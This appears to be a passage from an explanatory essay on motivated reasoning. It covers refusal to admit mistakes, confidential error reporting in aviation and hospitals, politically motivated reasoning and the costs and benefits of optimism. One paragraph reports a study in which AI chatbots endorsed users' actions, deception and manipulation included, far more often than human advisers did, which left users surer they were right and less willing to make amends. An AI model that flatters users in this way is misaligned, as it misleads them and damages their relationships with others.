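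This helps to explain why politicians fear reversals despite the findings of Henderson and colleagues. John Kerry's change of position on the Iraq War arguably lost him the 2004 presidential election, and voters could see it as either a change of values or a calculation. The psychologists Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt reported in 2017 that people see leaders as hypocrites when they abandon a position they had justified on moral grounds. An invented politician also has no opponents running advertisements about his admission, and people rating him lose nothing if they misjudge him. A real politician's own supporters may also punish him.

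Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, and participants risked a few cents at most. John and colleagues suggest that in cultures that value group harmony more, people might save face by publicly agreeing with the correction. If so, public agreement there would be poor evidence that people had changed their minds.

### What people gain from refusing

People also refuse to admit mistakes that everyone can see, even when, by the formula, they have nothing left to hide. One reason is that refusing can feel good. Tyler Okimoto, Michael Wenzel and Kyli Hedrick reported in 2013 that people who refused to apologise for something they had done wrong had higher self-esteem than those who didn't refuse. They also felt more powerful and truer to their own values, which accounted for the rise in self-esteem. In one comparison the researchers had people write an e-mail either apologising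 or refusing to, so the difference is not only due to the kind of person who refuses.

This benefit can be added to the formula. If refusing is worth g to the manager in self-regard, silence or denial pays when:

k < [0.214 × (1 − r) + g] ÷ r

With a 90% chance of exposure and g at 0.10, she would refuse to admit the error unless the extra penalty was above 0.13. Without g, the threshold would be 0.02. Even if exposure is certain, she does better to refuse as long as g is larger than k. Refusing may still be short-sighted, because the feeling comes at once and the penalty comes later, just as the tedium of rewriting instructions weighs too heavily on Monday evening. Okimoto and colleagues measured how people felt soon after refusing, so their results don't show whether people were still glad a month later if the person they had hurt was still angry.

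Other people usually limit this benefit. A friend who hears about a quarrel may say that an apology is due, which makes it hard to keep feeling principled. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first released in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon studied what happens when people take their quarrels to chatbots instead. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

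They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got agreeable responses became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got less agreeable ones. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the difference may come from the less agreeable responses making people less sure of themselves. The experiments also measured only what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologized.

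The finding is still relevant to face-saving, because these participants had no audience to impress. Kunda thought people need a reasonable case before they can believe what they want, and a chatbot that takes the user's side supplies one. If the manager described the trial to such a chatbot, including the busiest month and the small sample, she might go into the directors' meeting sincerely convinced that the auditor owed her an apology.

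### Making admission cheaper

An organisation that wants to hear about mistakes can change what people stand to gain or lose by admitting them. Aviation did so after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way in to land in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed at the same place six weeks earlier because of the same misunderstanding. The crew had told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

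In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others have sent about two million reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator also waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. In the formula, removing names takes away the loss of reputation from confessing. The waiver adds a penalty for silence, since a pilot who keeps quiet and is found out gets the full punishment.

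Fear of punishment had kept Danish air traffic controllers from reporting incidents, so in 2001 a new law made reports confidential and exempt from punishment, and made it an offence not to report. According to Peter Nørbjerg (2003), the number of reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Carelessness is very unlikely to explain so large a rise, so most such incidents must have gone unreported before. Because the law both protected controllers who reported and penalised those who didn't, we can't tell from the figures which change mattered more. The figures also don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented, which is harder to show.

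Admitting error is harder for hospitals, because they must admit it to the person they harmed, who can sue. From the early 2000s, the University of Michigan Health System told patients about errors, apologised and offered compensation when it was at fault, and defended its staff when it was not. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the periods before and after this policy began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospital's spending on liability also fell.

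Claims were falling across Michigan at the time, and the study had no comparison hospitals, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the programme. In 2018 Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with others that hadn't. Trends in new claims and legal costs were better at some of the four and worse at none. The benefit was smaller than Michigan's, but the results are enough to counter the hospital lawyers' main fear, that admitting errors would bring many more lawsuits.

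Legal protection for apologies seems to do less on its own. Most American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws did not substantially change surgeons' risk of a claim, and that non-surgeons became more likely to be sued. One plausible reason is that a botched operation is often obvious, while a patient may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The laws encouraged doctors to reveal hidden errors without providing the explanation and offer of compensation that came with Michigan's apologies.

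The furniture company can't make the manager's report anonymous, because everyone knows the project is hers. The directors could have the auditor send his findings to them and to her on the same morning, so that she couldn't hide the trial's results. They would still depend on her for information an auditor won't find, such as a supplier's private warning that the next version will be late. She will probably pass it on more readily if the last manager who brought them bad news kept his job and his standing.

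## Beliefs that show loyalty to a group

The manager's directors want her forecasts to be accurate, even if they think less of her when one fails. On a few public questions, such as gun control or climate change, an opinion also shows which side a person is on, and the manager's friends may care more about that than about whether she is right. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people respond with identity-protective reasoning, which means judging evidence so as to stay in good standing with their group.

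### Why fitting in can be the better bargain

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that a citizen who is wrong about climate change doesn't make the climate any worse, because her vote, her shopping and her arguments have too little effect. But if she disagrees with the people she depends on, she may lose their trust, her place in the community or even work. She can avoid this by knowing what people like her think, without understanding the science. She therefore benefits from reading the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with them. Everyone else has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the public takes far longer to reach the right answer and lives with worse policies in the meantime.

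Suppose the manager's town is voting on a flood barrier. The engineers' evidence is good, and the barrier would make each of the 10,000 voters $500 better off. Her friends think it is a waste of money. If she sides with the engineers, there is a 5% chance of a falling-out that would be as bad for her as losing $1,000, so her expected loss is equivalent to $50.

| | Most voters side with their friends, and the town builds nothing | Most voters follow the evidence, and the town builds the barrier |
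|---|---|---|
| She sides with her friends | $0 | $500 |
| She follows the evidence | −$50 | $450 |

The manager is $50 better off siding with her friends, whatever the other voters do. If her vote has one chance in 5,000 of deciding the result, following the evidence is worth an extra 10 cents to her. Caplan's voter also makes an error that costs her almost nothing, but she gains a pleasant belief, while the manager keeps her friends.

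If every voter reasons like this, everyone ends up with $0. If everyone followed the evidence, each would gain $500, and doing so would no longer offend their friends. That makes the problem easier to solve than overfishing, where each fisherman gains by taking more even if all the others hold back. Once the manager expects her friends to change their minds, she has no reason not to change hers, so a few respected people who switch publicly might lead the rest to switch too.

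Kahan and colleagues stress that questions that divide people by group are rare. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. When a question does divide them, the researchers consider identity-protective reasoning "perfectly rational, from an individual-welfare perspective". They mean instrumentally rational, since this reasoning plainly fails the epistemic standard.

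However, the table only gives the manager a reason to tell her friends that she opposes the barrier, or to keep quiet. She could still believe the engineers and vote for the barrier in secret. She has a reason to change her belief only if pretending is difficult or unpleasant, as von Hippel and Trivers supposed it is.

### How much politics bends judgement

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants. In each, researchers took one piece of information and varied whether it suited people's politics. In an example from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters murder. The methods were the same whichever result a study reported, but both camps thought the studies that agreed with them were better done. In other experiments, the researchers varied the source. Both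 Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy better when told that their own party's members of Congress supported it.

Across the 51 experiments, the correlation between how well information suited people and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some psychologists had expected a larger difference between the two groups, because earlier research linked conservatism to rigid thinking.

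The size of the bias varied widely between experiments, and Ditto and colleagues could not explain why. They estimate that the true effect in any one experiment could lie between almost zero and 0.49. The nine unpublished experiments averaged 0.139 and the published ones 0.266, so the published record may exaggerate the bias, although the researchers' other checks found no sign of this.

### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

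Kahan and colleagues predicted that people who are good with numbers would be the most divided, because they have the skill to find support for their side. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented study and asked what it showed. One version looked like this:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

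The figures favour the ban, because crime rose in 75% of the cities that had one and in 84% of those that didn't. At first glance the ban looks harmful, because that 75% amounts to 223 cities. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer, or saw them as the results of a skin cream trial.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% were right about guns. Highly numerate people whose politics favoured the correct answer on guns were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than equally numerate people whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues propose that the quick, wrong answer occurs to everyone first, that people who like it stop there, and that people who dislike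 it look harder, so the numerate ones find the mistake.

If this is right, teaching people more science and mathematics will not end such disputes. Kahan (2017) argued in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that correct information is not enough either, and that the remedy is to keep positions on facts from becoming signs of group identity.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication, but Kahan's research group questioned in a blog post whether their study was a convincing test (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017). Kahan also argued that a proper test needed a large sample representative of Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran such a test with 2,355 people, after one of the original researchers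 had agreed that the sample was representative enough. They put the original numbers into invented studies on five subjects, including gun control.

People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped people equally whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the political bias was about 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the original result, of which one succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. On this evidence, better numeracy would make both sides more accurate without closing the gap between them.

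A preregistered study from November 2025, in which 504 people in Britain rated 4,963 news messages, points the same way. Participants favoured messages that suited them, and more reflective people were about as biased as the rest. On political topics, they were probably a little less biased. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) partly supports Kahan. It reports that people with higher cognitive ability judged news better even when the truth contradicted their own position, but that on some complex topics higher ability made the bias worse.

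Some of the bias may arise because Kahan's table is hard to interpret. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues used a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism in German towns. Participants again did better when the right answer suited their ideology. Instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Someone who can't make sense of a table may fall back on what she already believes, without any wish to protect that belief.

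### Loyalty or honest distrust?

The same objection applies to most of the experiments that Ditto and colleagues collected. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard designs change more than what people want to believe. A study that finds that the death penalty deters murder may be unwelcome to someone who opposes it, but it also contradicts what she already believes. A Democrat who hears that Democrats in Congress support a bill has learned something relevant, because people who share her aims have looked at it and approved. This makes it hard to tell a motive from a strong prior belief, as it was when the manager doubted her auditor.

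In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan says that people showing confirmation bias weigh new evidence according to what they already believe about the facts, while people engaged in politically motivated reasoning weigh it according to their politics. The two are hard to separate because most people's beliefs about gun control already match their politics, so both usually produce the same answers.

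Ditto and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out the innocent explanation completely. They tried to make it less likely by including only experiments in which people judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study, rather than the topic as a whole. This helps less than it might seem, because a surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study's methods.

Little and Nunnari found that an endorsement from people's own party changed their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason to support the measure did. It made no difference whether people saw the endorsement before or after the reason, so they were probably not showing blind loyalty and may simply have trusted their party's judgement.

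Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment whose result could not come from honest distrust of a source. He used the same method as the study that found no effect of good news about leukaemia survival, in which people make a guess, are told it is too high or too low, and judge whether the message comes from a truthful source. His subjects were about 900 Americans who preferred one party to the other, and he asked them about politically charged facts, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. A person's guess already reflects every source she trusts, so honest distrust gave her no reason to believe "too high" more than "too low", or the reverse.

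People nevertheless thought that messages favouring their party were 9.1 points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other. The bias was clear on eight of the nine political subjects and stronger among committed partisans. Thaler found it again a year later when he repeated the experiment with new participants. People also trusted the false messages about 6 points more than the true ones. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they preferred, so false messages usually pointed further in that direction and true ones pointed back.

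Thaler's experiment is the best evidence that political wishes distort people's judgement of facts, but it is weaker evidence that people do this to keep their friends. His participants answered online, without friends watching, and could earn more by being accurate. He assumes in his model that people distort beliefs because they find some more attractive than others, not because the distortion achieves anything. Loyalty might have become a habit that persists in private, but his experiment can't show that.

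The apparent conflict between Thaler's result and Little and Nunnari's may come from their choice of topics. Thaler asked about subjects like guns, immigration and race, while Little and Nunnari used ballot measures with supporters in both parties, such as a change to Colorado's voting system. If only a few questions become badges of identity, as Kahan says, researchers should find bias on Thaler's subjects and little on the ballot measures.

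To test Kahan's explanation directly, researchers would have to change how much people need to belong and see whether their beliefs change as a result. Merola describes such an experiment, with more than 2,000 Americans, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* Researchers tell a random subset of participants that their earlier answers were unlike everyone else's, then measure how well participants learn awkward facts about unemployment and the deficit under presidents of each party. The description gives no results.

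### How often dissenters pay

Kahan and colleagues write that the consequences of dissent "could be devastating", but their experiment did not measure those consequences. In a 2015 post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog, Kahan doubted that many ordinary people define themselves by ideological groups, since only "very odd people" spend much time thinking about politics. He thinks the groups that matter are the people someone has personal ties with, who tend to share her values. But friends who seldom think about politics seem unlikely to end a friendship over someone's opinion of a flood barrier.

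Surveys show that many people fear being punished for their political views. In a 2020 poll by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, 62% said that the political climate kept them from saying things they believed, and 32% worried that their political views could harm their careers. In a 2021 survey by the Survey Center on American Life, a smaller share of adults, about 15%, said they had ever ended a friendship over politics. Many of those friends were probably on opposite sides, so the break was not a group punishing one of its own members. Neither survey measures how often people lose anything by breaking with their own side on a question of fact.

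For prominent people the penalty can be severe. Of the ten Republicans in the House of Representatives who voted to impeach Donald Trump in 2021, four lost their next primary, four retired, and only two won re-election. On this evidence, politicians have the most to lose by changing their minds. Little and Nunnari suggest that researchers should worry less about motivated reasoning in ordinary voters and more about it in politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing.

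In the barrier example, if the chance of a falling-out were 1% instead of 5%, siding with the engineers would still have an expected cost of $10, far more than the 10 cents it would gain the manager. But this assumes that being right is worth nothing else to her. John and colleagues found that people who changed their minds in response to evidence looked more intelligent to observers. If the manager valued that respect, or her own sense of having judged honestly, at $20, she would do better to side with the engineers at a 1% risk and with her friends at a 5% risk. Her best choice therefore depends heavily on how often groups punish dissent, which nobody seems to have measured well.

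### When the belief guides a private choice

Kahan's bargain looks worst when the believer has to act on the belief herself. Suppose the manager comes to share her friends' view that people exaggerate the danger of floods and cancels the flood insurance on her own house. If she faces a 1% chance each year of $200,000 in flood damage and the policy costs $1,200 a year, cancelling leaves her $800 a year worse off on average. That is 16 times what she gained by agreeing with her friends about the barrier. Thaler cites research showing that partisan beliefs affect what people buy, how they invest and how they protect their health.

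COVID-19 vaccination shows how much harm beliefs held out of group loyalty can do. In September 2021, 90% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans told the health-research organisation KFF that they had received at least one dose. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) linked deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration and compared them with the number expected from earlier years. The excess death rates of Republican and Democratic voters were similar until vaccines became available to all adults, after which the Republican rate was 43% higher. The gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated, although the researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated.

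Loyalty need not explain the whole difference. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 Americans, Democrats and Republicans were equally good at interpreting tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Pennycook and colleagues, in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, found that opinion was more politically divided in the United States than in the other two countries. American sceptics tended to distrust mainstream news and trust conservative outlets, so many of them may have sincerely believed what their usual sources told them.

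A belief that does a person little harm as an opinion about public policy can do them great harm when it guides decisions about their own health. The amount of harm depends on the person. For a healthy 20-year-old, the added risk from refusing the vaccine was small, and the approval of friends might have outweighed it. For a 70-year-old, the risk was far larger.

Some people protected both their health and their friendships by getting vaccinated in secret. In July 2021 Priscilla Frase, a doctor at a hospital in rural Missouri, said that several people had come for the vaccine in disguise and begged the staff not to tell anyone. They feared what their friends, relatives or colleagues would say, but they had not changed their beliefs about the vaccine to fit in.

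## Whether comforting and flattering beliefs improve people's lives

The Missourians who got vaccinated in disguise kept their friends without giving up an accurate belief. Many people find it harder to keep both. A false belief serves someone's overall interests only if her life goes better with it than it would have with an accurate one. To show that it does, a researcher would have to consider everything the person cares about, over a period long enough for the consequences to appear.

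If the manager stays too optimistic about the ordering system, she may sleep better for six months, but she will equip too many shops with it and may have to explain this to the directors. A researcher who asked her in the third month how she felt would record the good sleep but not these later consequences.

The ideal experiment would give a random half of a large group an inflated belief and follow both halves for years, but researchers could hardly mislead people about their health or careers for that long. Drobner and Goerg came close when they used an article about IQ tests to raise people's opinions of their rank, but they measured the effect within a single session.

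Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from comparing people who already hold rosy beliefs with people who don't, and such comparisons can mislead. Happy people may think well of themselves because they are happy. Someone who rates her talents generously may also rate her life generously, whatever she feels. Many questionnaires also measure a cheerful or boastful temperament without checking whether people's beliefs are false. A woman who correctly expects a promotion may be happier than a gloomy colleague, but her happiness can't show that false beliefs help.

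### The argument over positive illusions

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown challenged the long-standing view that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. They argued that most healthy people overrate their own qualities, exaggerate their control over events and expect an unrealistically good future. In their account, these "positive illusions" help people be happy, care about others and work productively, especially when life is going badly. Part of their evidence was that mildly depressed people and people with low self-esteem seemed to have fewer of these illusions.

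Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in 1994 that the evidence didn't support such a broad claim. Many of the studies didn't measure whether people's views of themselves were accurate. If most people rate themselves above average, some of them are probably wrong, but a researcher who doesn't know which ones can't tell whether the mistaken people are healthier. In 1995, with David Funder, they compared how young adults described themselves with how trained examiners and friends described them. Those who described themselves more favorably than others described them seemed less well adjusted and had poorer social skills.

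Miron Zuckerman and Raymond Knee objected that this kind of comparison could produce such a result by itself. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate their own leadership at 7 out of 10. Ann's friends like her and rate her 8 for both leadership and happiness, while Ben's friends dislike him and rate him 4 for both. If a researcher subtracts the friends' leadership rating from the person's own, Ann scores −1 and Ben scores +3. Ben then appears both self-flattering and unhappy, but only because his friends dislike him. Comparing people whose friends gave them the same leadership rating avoids the problem.

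Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, tried to settle the argument by combining 299 samples with 126,916 people. They studied self-enhancement, the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. In the few studies that used the faulty subtraction and also took the measure of adjustment from other people's ratings, people who overrated themselves looked worse off. The rest gave these results:

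| What people tended to overrate | What researchers compared it with | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves in general | Their own reports of happiness and low depression | 0.18 | 237 |
| Themselves in general | Other people's ratings of their happiness and mental health | 0.12 | 29 |
| Themselves in general | How favourably strangers rated them | 0.11 | 22 |
| Themselves in general | How favourably people who knew them rated them | −0.04 | 30 |
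| Competence and assertiveness | Others' ratings of their assertiveness and status | 0.21 | 17 |
| Competence and assertiveness | Others' ratings of their warmth and honesty | −0.10 | 24 |
| Warmth and morality | Others' ratings of their warmth and honesty | 0.12 | 9 |

A correlation of 0.18 is small. About 56 in 100 people who flatter themselves more than the typical person would be happier than typical, compared with 44 in 100 of the rest. The link was about the same for men and women, young and old, and Americans and East Asians. It was no stronger among people facing illness or other hardship (0.16), which counts against the idea that illusions matter most in bad times.

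The social benefits are more mixed. People who overrate their competence seem more assertive but colder. People who think too well of themselves make a good impression on strangers, but the advantage disappears among people who know them (the estimate of −0.04 could be due to chance). This fits the experiments on persuasion, in which confident contestants won over employers who saw them for a few seconds. The manager's directors have known her for years, so she can expect less benefit from thinking too well of herself.

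### What the happiness figures leave open

Only 25 of the 237 studies of self-reported happiness compared people's opinions of themselves with a test score or other people's judgement. Most of the others used questionnaires that measured traits such as narcissism or the habit of giving answers that make one look good. Dufner and colleagues found a similar correlation (0.20) in the 25 stricter studies, so the link between flattering self-views and happiness doesn't come only from talented people who rate themselves highly with good reason.

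The link between positive illusions and mental health could still come from people rating themselves generously. The blog Replication Index makes this criticism and notes that a study by Taylor's own group found no significant link between measures of positive illusions and peers' ratings of people's mental health. Dufner and colleagues partly answer it with six studies in which mental health experts rated 681 people, where the correlation was 0.25. But experts depend heavily on what people tell them, and someone who presents herself well on a questionnaire may also do so in an interview.

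Ten studies followed 1,432 people over time. Those who started one standard deviation higher in self-enhancement were later about 0.14 standard deviations better adjusted than their earlier adjustment would predict. This is the best evidence that self-flattery makes people happier, but the influence seems to run both ways. Dufner and colleagues cite several studies in which happier people went on to flatter themselves more. In *Antecedents, consequences, and mechanisms*, Dufner, Reitz and Zander tested for effects in both directions among 709 German pupils over a school year and found some evidence that self-flattery and well-being reinforce each other. Temperament may also produce both. Sedikides (2022), in *Self enhancement and physical health*, notes that the association between self-enhancement and psychological health is partly heritable.

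Another question is whether the error itself does any good. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested six rival hypotheses on 2,823 people. The results for people's own sense of well-being mostly favoured the idea that thinking well of oneself goes with feeling good, whether or not the opinion is accurate. If so, a clever woman who knows she is clever feels as good as an average one who wrongly thinks she is. The average woman still gains from her mistake, because an accurate opinion of herself would be lower. But anyone who can improve at something she cares about could get the same satisfaction without the error.

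Dufner and colleagues could not tell whether there is a best amount of self-flattery, because very few researchers had looked for one. The question matters because the trade-off models predict that a little bias helps and a lot does harm, and a single correlation averages the two effects together.

### Do depressed people see more clearly?

If illusions keep people healthy, depressed people might be the ones who see the world as it is. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported evidence for this in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button and watched whether a green light came on. When the light came on equally often whether or not they pressed, mildly depressed students tended to notice that they had no control, while the others often thought they had some. Bénabou and Tirole cite this result when they argue that moderate overconfidence is valuable.

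Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. Each person had 40 rounds with the button. Some had no control over the light, which came on a quarter or three-quarters of the time whatever they did, while others had some control. Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more accurately or were less overconfident about their scores on an intelligence test. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, perhaps because they were also more anxious.

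The newest review doesn't entirely rule out the original result. Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026), in *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, combined 151 samples totalling 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. They were more likely to outperform non-depressed people when judging how much control they had, on complicated tasks and on questions about themselves. Severely depressed patients tended to be less accurate. Researchers who didn't mention depressive realism were more likely to find that depressed people's judgement was worse, so expectations may have affected what they found or chose to publish.

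Even if depressed people do judge their control more accurately in the button task, they may not be reasoning better. Suppose the light comes on in three-quarters of rounds whatever anyone does. An energetic person who presses in 36 of the 40 rounds sees the light come on 27 times after pressing, and has only four other rounds to compare. Someone who presses half the time sees 15 lights in 20 rounds with the button and 15 in 20 without it, so the lack of control is obvious. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* tests whether depressed people do better because they press less and so collect better evidence. If so, the illusion of control is a side effect of trying things, and we learn little from it about whether it makes people healthier.

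### Eighteen years of forecasts

A stricter way to measure error is to ask people what they expect and later compare it with what happened. Every year from 1991 to 2009, interviewers for the British Household Panel Survey asked people whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially in a year's time, and how the past year had turned out. de Meza and Dawson (2020), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, used the answers of 1,601 people who took part in all 18 rounds. If a person's finances stayed the same, expecting to be better off counted as an error of +1 and expecting to be worse off as −1. Averaging each person's errors over the years removes most of the effect of bad luck and leaves their usual bias.

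They then compared this bias with two measures of well-being, while holding constant how people's finances had turned out, along with income, education, marital status and other circumstances. One measure was a 12-question test of psychological distress that runs from 0 to 36, with an average of 10.9. The other was satisfaction with life on a seven-point scale. For life satisfaction, the part of their equation that depends on the average error e is:

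0.09e − 0.54e²

This has the same form as the trade-off formula ab − cb², so the best bias is again a/(2c), which is 0.08 here and 0.27 for distress. The table shows what the two equations predict for people with different biases, compared with someone whose errors average zero.

| Average error | Distress (higher is worse) | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | +3.28 | −0.63 |
| −0.50 | +1.11 | −0.18 |
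| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.25 | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| +0.50 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| +1.00 | +0.96 | −0.45 |

de Meza and Dawson conclude that realists fare best. On their own figures, people who are slightly too hopeful do about as well, and perhaps a shade better on distress, where the range of plausible values for the best bias (0.12 to 0.43) doesn't include zero. A bias of 0.25 means expecting one step too much in about one year out of four. Large errors do go with lower well-being, and pessimism is worse than optimism of the same size. An average of +1 would require someone to be a full step too hopeful every year for 18 years, which must be rare.

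De Meza and Dawson's 2020 analysis is the best evidence on whether optimism improves people's lives over a long period, but it can't show what would have happened to the same people with accurate beliefs. Unhappy people may expect the worst because they are unhappy, which could explain why pessimists do badly but not why strong optimists do too. Stress could make people worse at forecasting in either direction, but de Meza and Dawson found no sign that people's forecasts became more accurate when their well-being improved. Personality didn't account for the pattern either. Cognitive ability might, because *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* links it to how realistic people are about their finances, and the 2020 analysis includes education but not ability.

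Holding circumstances constant may hide some effects of optimism. If hopeful people earn more because they try harder, the comparison leaves out the benefit of that extra income. De Meza and Dawson doubt that this matters much, citing experiments in which researchers raised people's optimism and found no significant effect on their performance. Financial optimists are also more likely to smoke, and because the analysis holds smoking constant, it leaves out that harm.

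Disappointment may explain some of what strong optimists lose. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* reports preliminary evidence that people feel worse afterwards if they end up less satisfied with life than they expected, but don't feel better if they end up more satisfied. De Meza and Dawson also describe a study in which students predicted an exam result just before they saw it, and the pain of high hopes outweighed the pleasure. But the students had almost no time to enjoy their hopes, so the study may have missed earlier benefits of optimism, such as better sleep a month before the result.

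### Starting a business

Optimistic entrepreneurs seem to earn less than other entrepreneurs, even though optimism could be especially useful to people who must persevere and convince lenders and customers. In *Curb your enthusiasm* (2019), de Meza, Dawson and two colleagues measured British people's optimism while they were still employees and followed those who later started businesses. Those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism. Because the researchers measured optimism beforehand, a disappointing business can't have caused their optimism.

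Optimistic business owners can earn less on average than realistic ones even if they run their businesses just as well. Suppose many people have jobs that pay $30,000 and ideas for businesses that would earn anything from $20,000 to $40,000, all equally likely. People who judge their ideas accurately start a business only if it would earn more than $30,000, so their businesses earn $35,000 on average. People who overrate their ideas by a quarter start any business that would earn more than $24,000, so theirs earn $32,000 on average. The optimists whose businesses earn $24,000 to $30,000 lose an average of $3,000 a year by leaving their jobs. The other optimists who start businesses lose nothing, because they would have started them even if they had judged their ideas accurately.

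The loss in earnings may overstate the loss in well-being, because some people would give up income to be their own boss. Customers may also gain from a useful product even if its inventor would have earned more elsewhere.

### Moderate and extreme optimists

Some economists think that a little optimism helps people. *Optimism and economic choice* (Puri and Robinson, 2007) measures optimism using an American survey that asks people about their finances and how long they expect to live. Each person's score is the age she expects to reach minus her life expectancy based on age, sex, race, education and smoking. Someone who expects to live to 88 but has a life expectancy of 82 has an optimism score of six years.

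In general, optimists worked longer hours, saved more, were more likely to pay their credit cards on time and planned to retire later. But Duke Today's *The Economic Power -- and Pitfalls -- of Optimism* (2007) reports that the most optimistic 5%, who expected on average to live about 20 years longer than life expectancy tables suggested, worked fewer hours, saved less, were less likely to pay off their cards regularly, and were more likely to smoke and to be day traders. Robinson compared optimism to red wine, which he said was healthy in moderation but not in excess.

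The trade-off models predict this pattern, and Bénabou and Tirole cite it in support of moderate optimism. But the survey covers people at only one point in time, and it can't show that optimism made anyone save. Someone who expects to live to 88 has good reason to save more and retire later than someone who expects to die at 82, whether or not she is right, so the measure may reflect planning for a long life more than general optimism. It may also reflect real knowledge about health. Puri and Robinson found that people whose fathers were still alive were about two years more optimistic, and the life tables don't take fathers into account. They argue that health can't explain everything, since optimists by this measure also expected the economy to improve.

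The extreme group is harder to interpret. About 8% of people said they would live to exactly 100. Puri and Robinson found few careless answers, but those would tend to fall in the top 5%, and people who answer carelessly may also be careless with credit cards. The survey also did not measure well-being. Saving more and working longer are prudent for many people, but someone who works until 75 expecting a long retirement she never gets is worse off for her optimism.

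### Patients who expect to live

In a study of 190 patients with incurable cancer, reported in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, about a third thought their treatment would cure them. For *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998) asked 917 hospital patients with advanced lung or colon cancer to estimate their chance of surviving six months, and to say whether they preferred treatment to extend life or care to relieve pain and discomfort.

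The patients overestimated their chances, while their doctors' estimates were fairly accurate. The odds of preferring life-extending treatment were 2.6 times as high among patients who were confident of living six months as among those who thought they had at least a 10% chance of dying by then. If 30 in 100 of the less hopeful patients preferred it, about 53 in 100 of the hopeful ones would. Patients who preferred it were more likely to undergo aggressive treatment, but Weeks and colleagues found that they were no more likely to survive six months, after allowing for how ill they were.

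For some of these patients, false hope probably led to weeks of harsh treatment that gained them no time. It is less certain that hope caused the choice. A patient determined to fight may come to believe that she will win, and some people would want every treatment even at a 5% chance. For them, choosing treatment is not a mistake, although they may misjudge their odds. Weeks and colleagues also measured survival, not how people felt. Some patients may have been happier in their last months because they expected to live longer, and others may have lost the chance to say goodbye.

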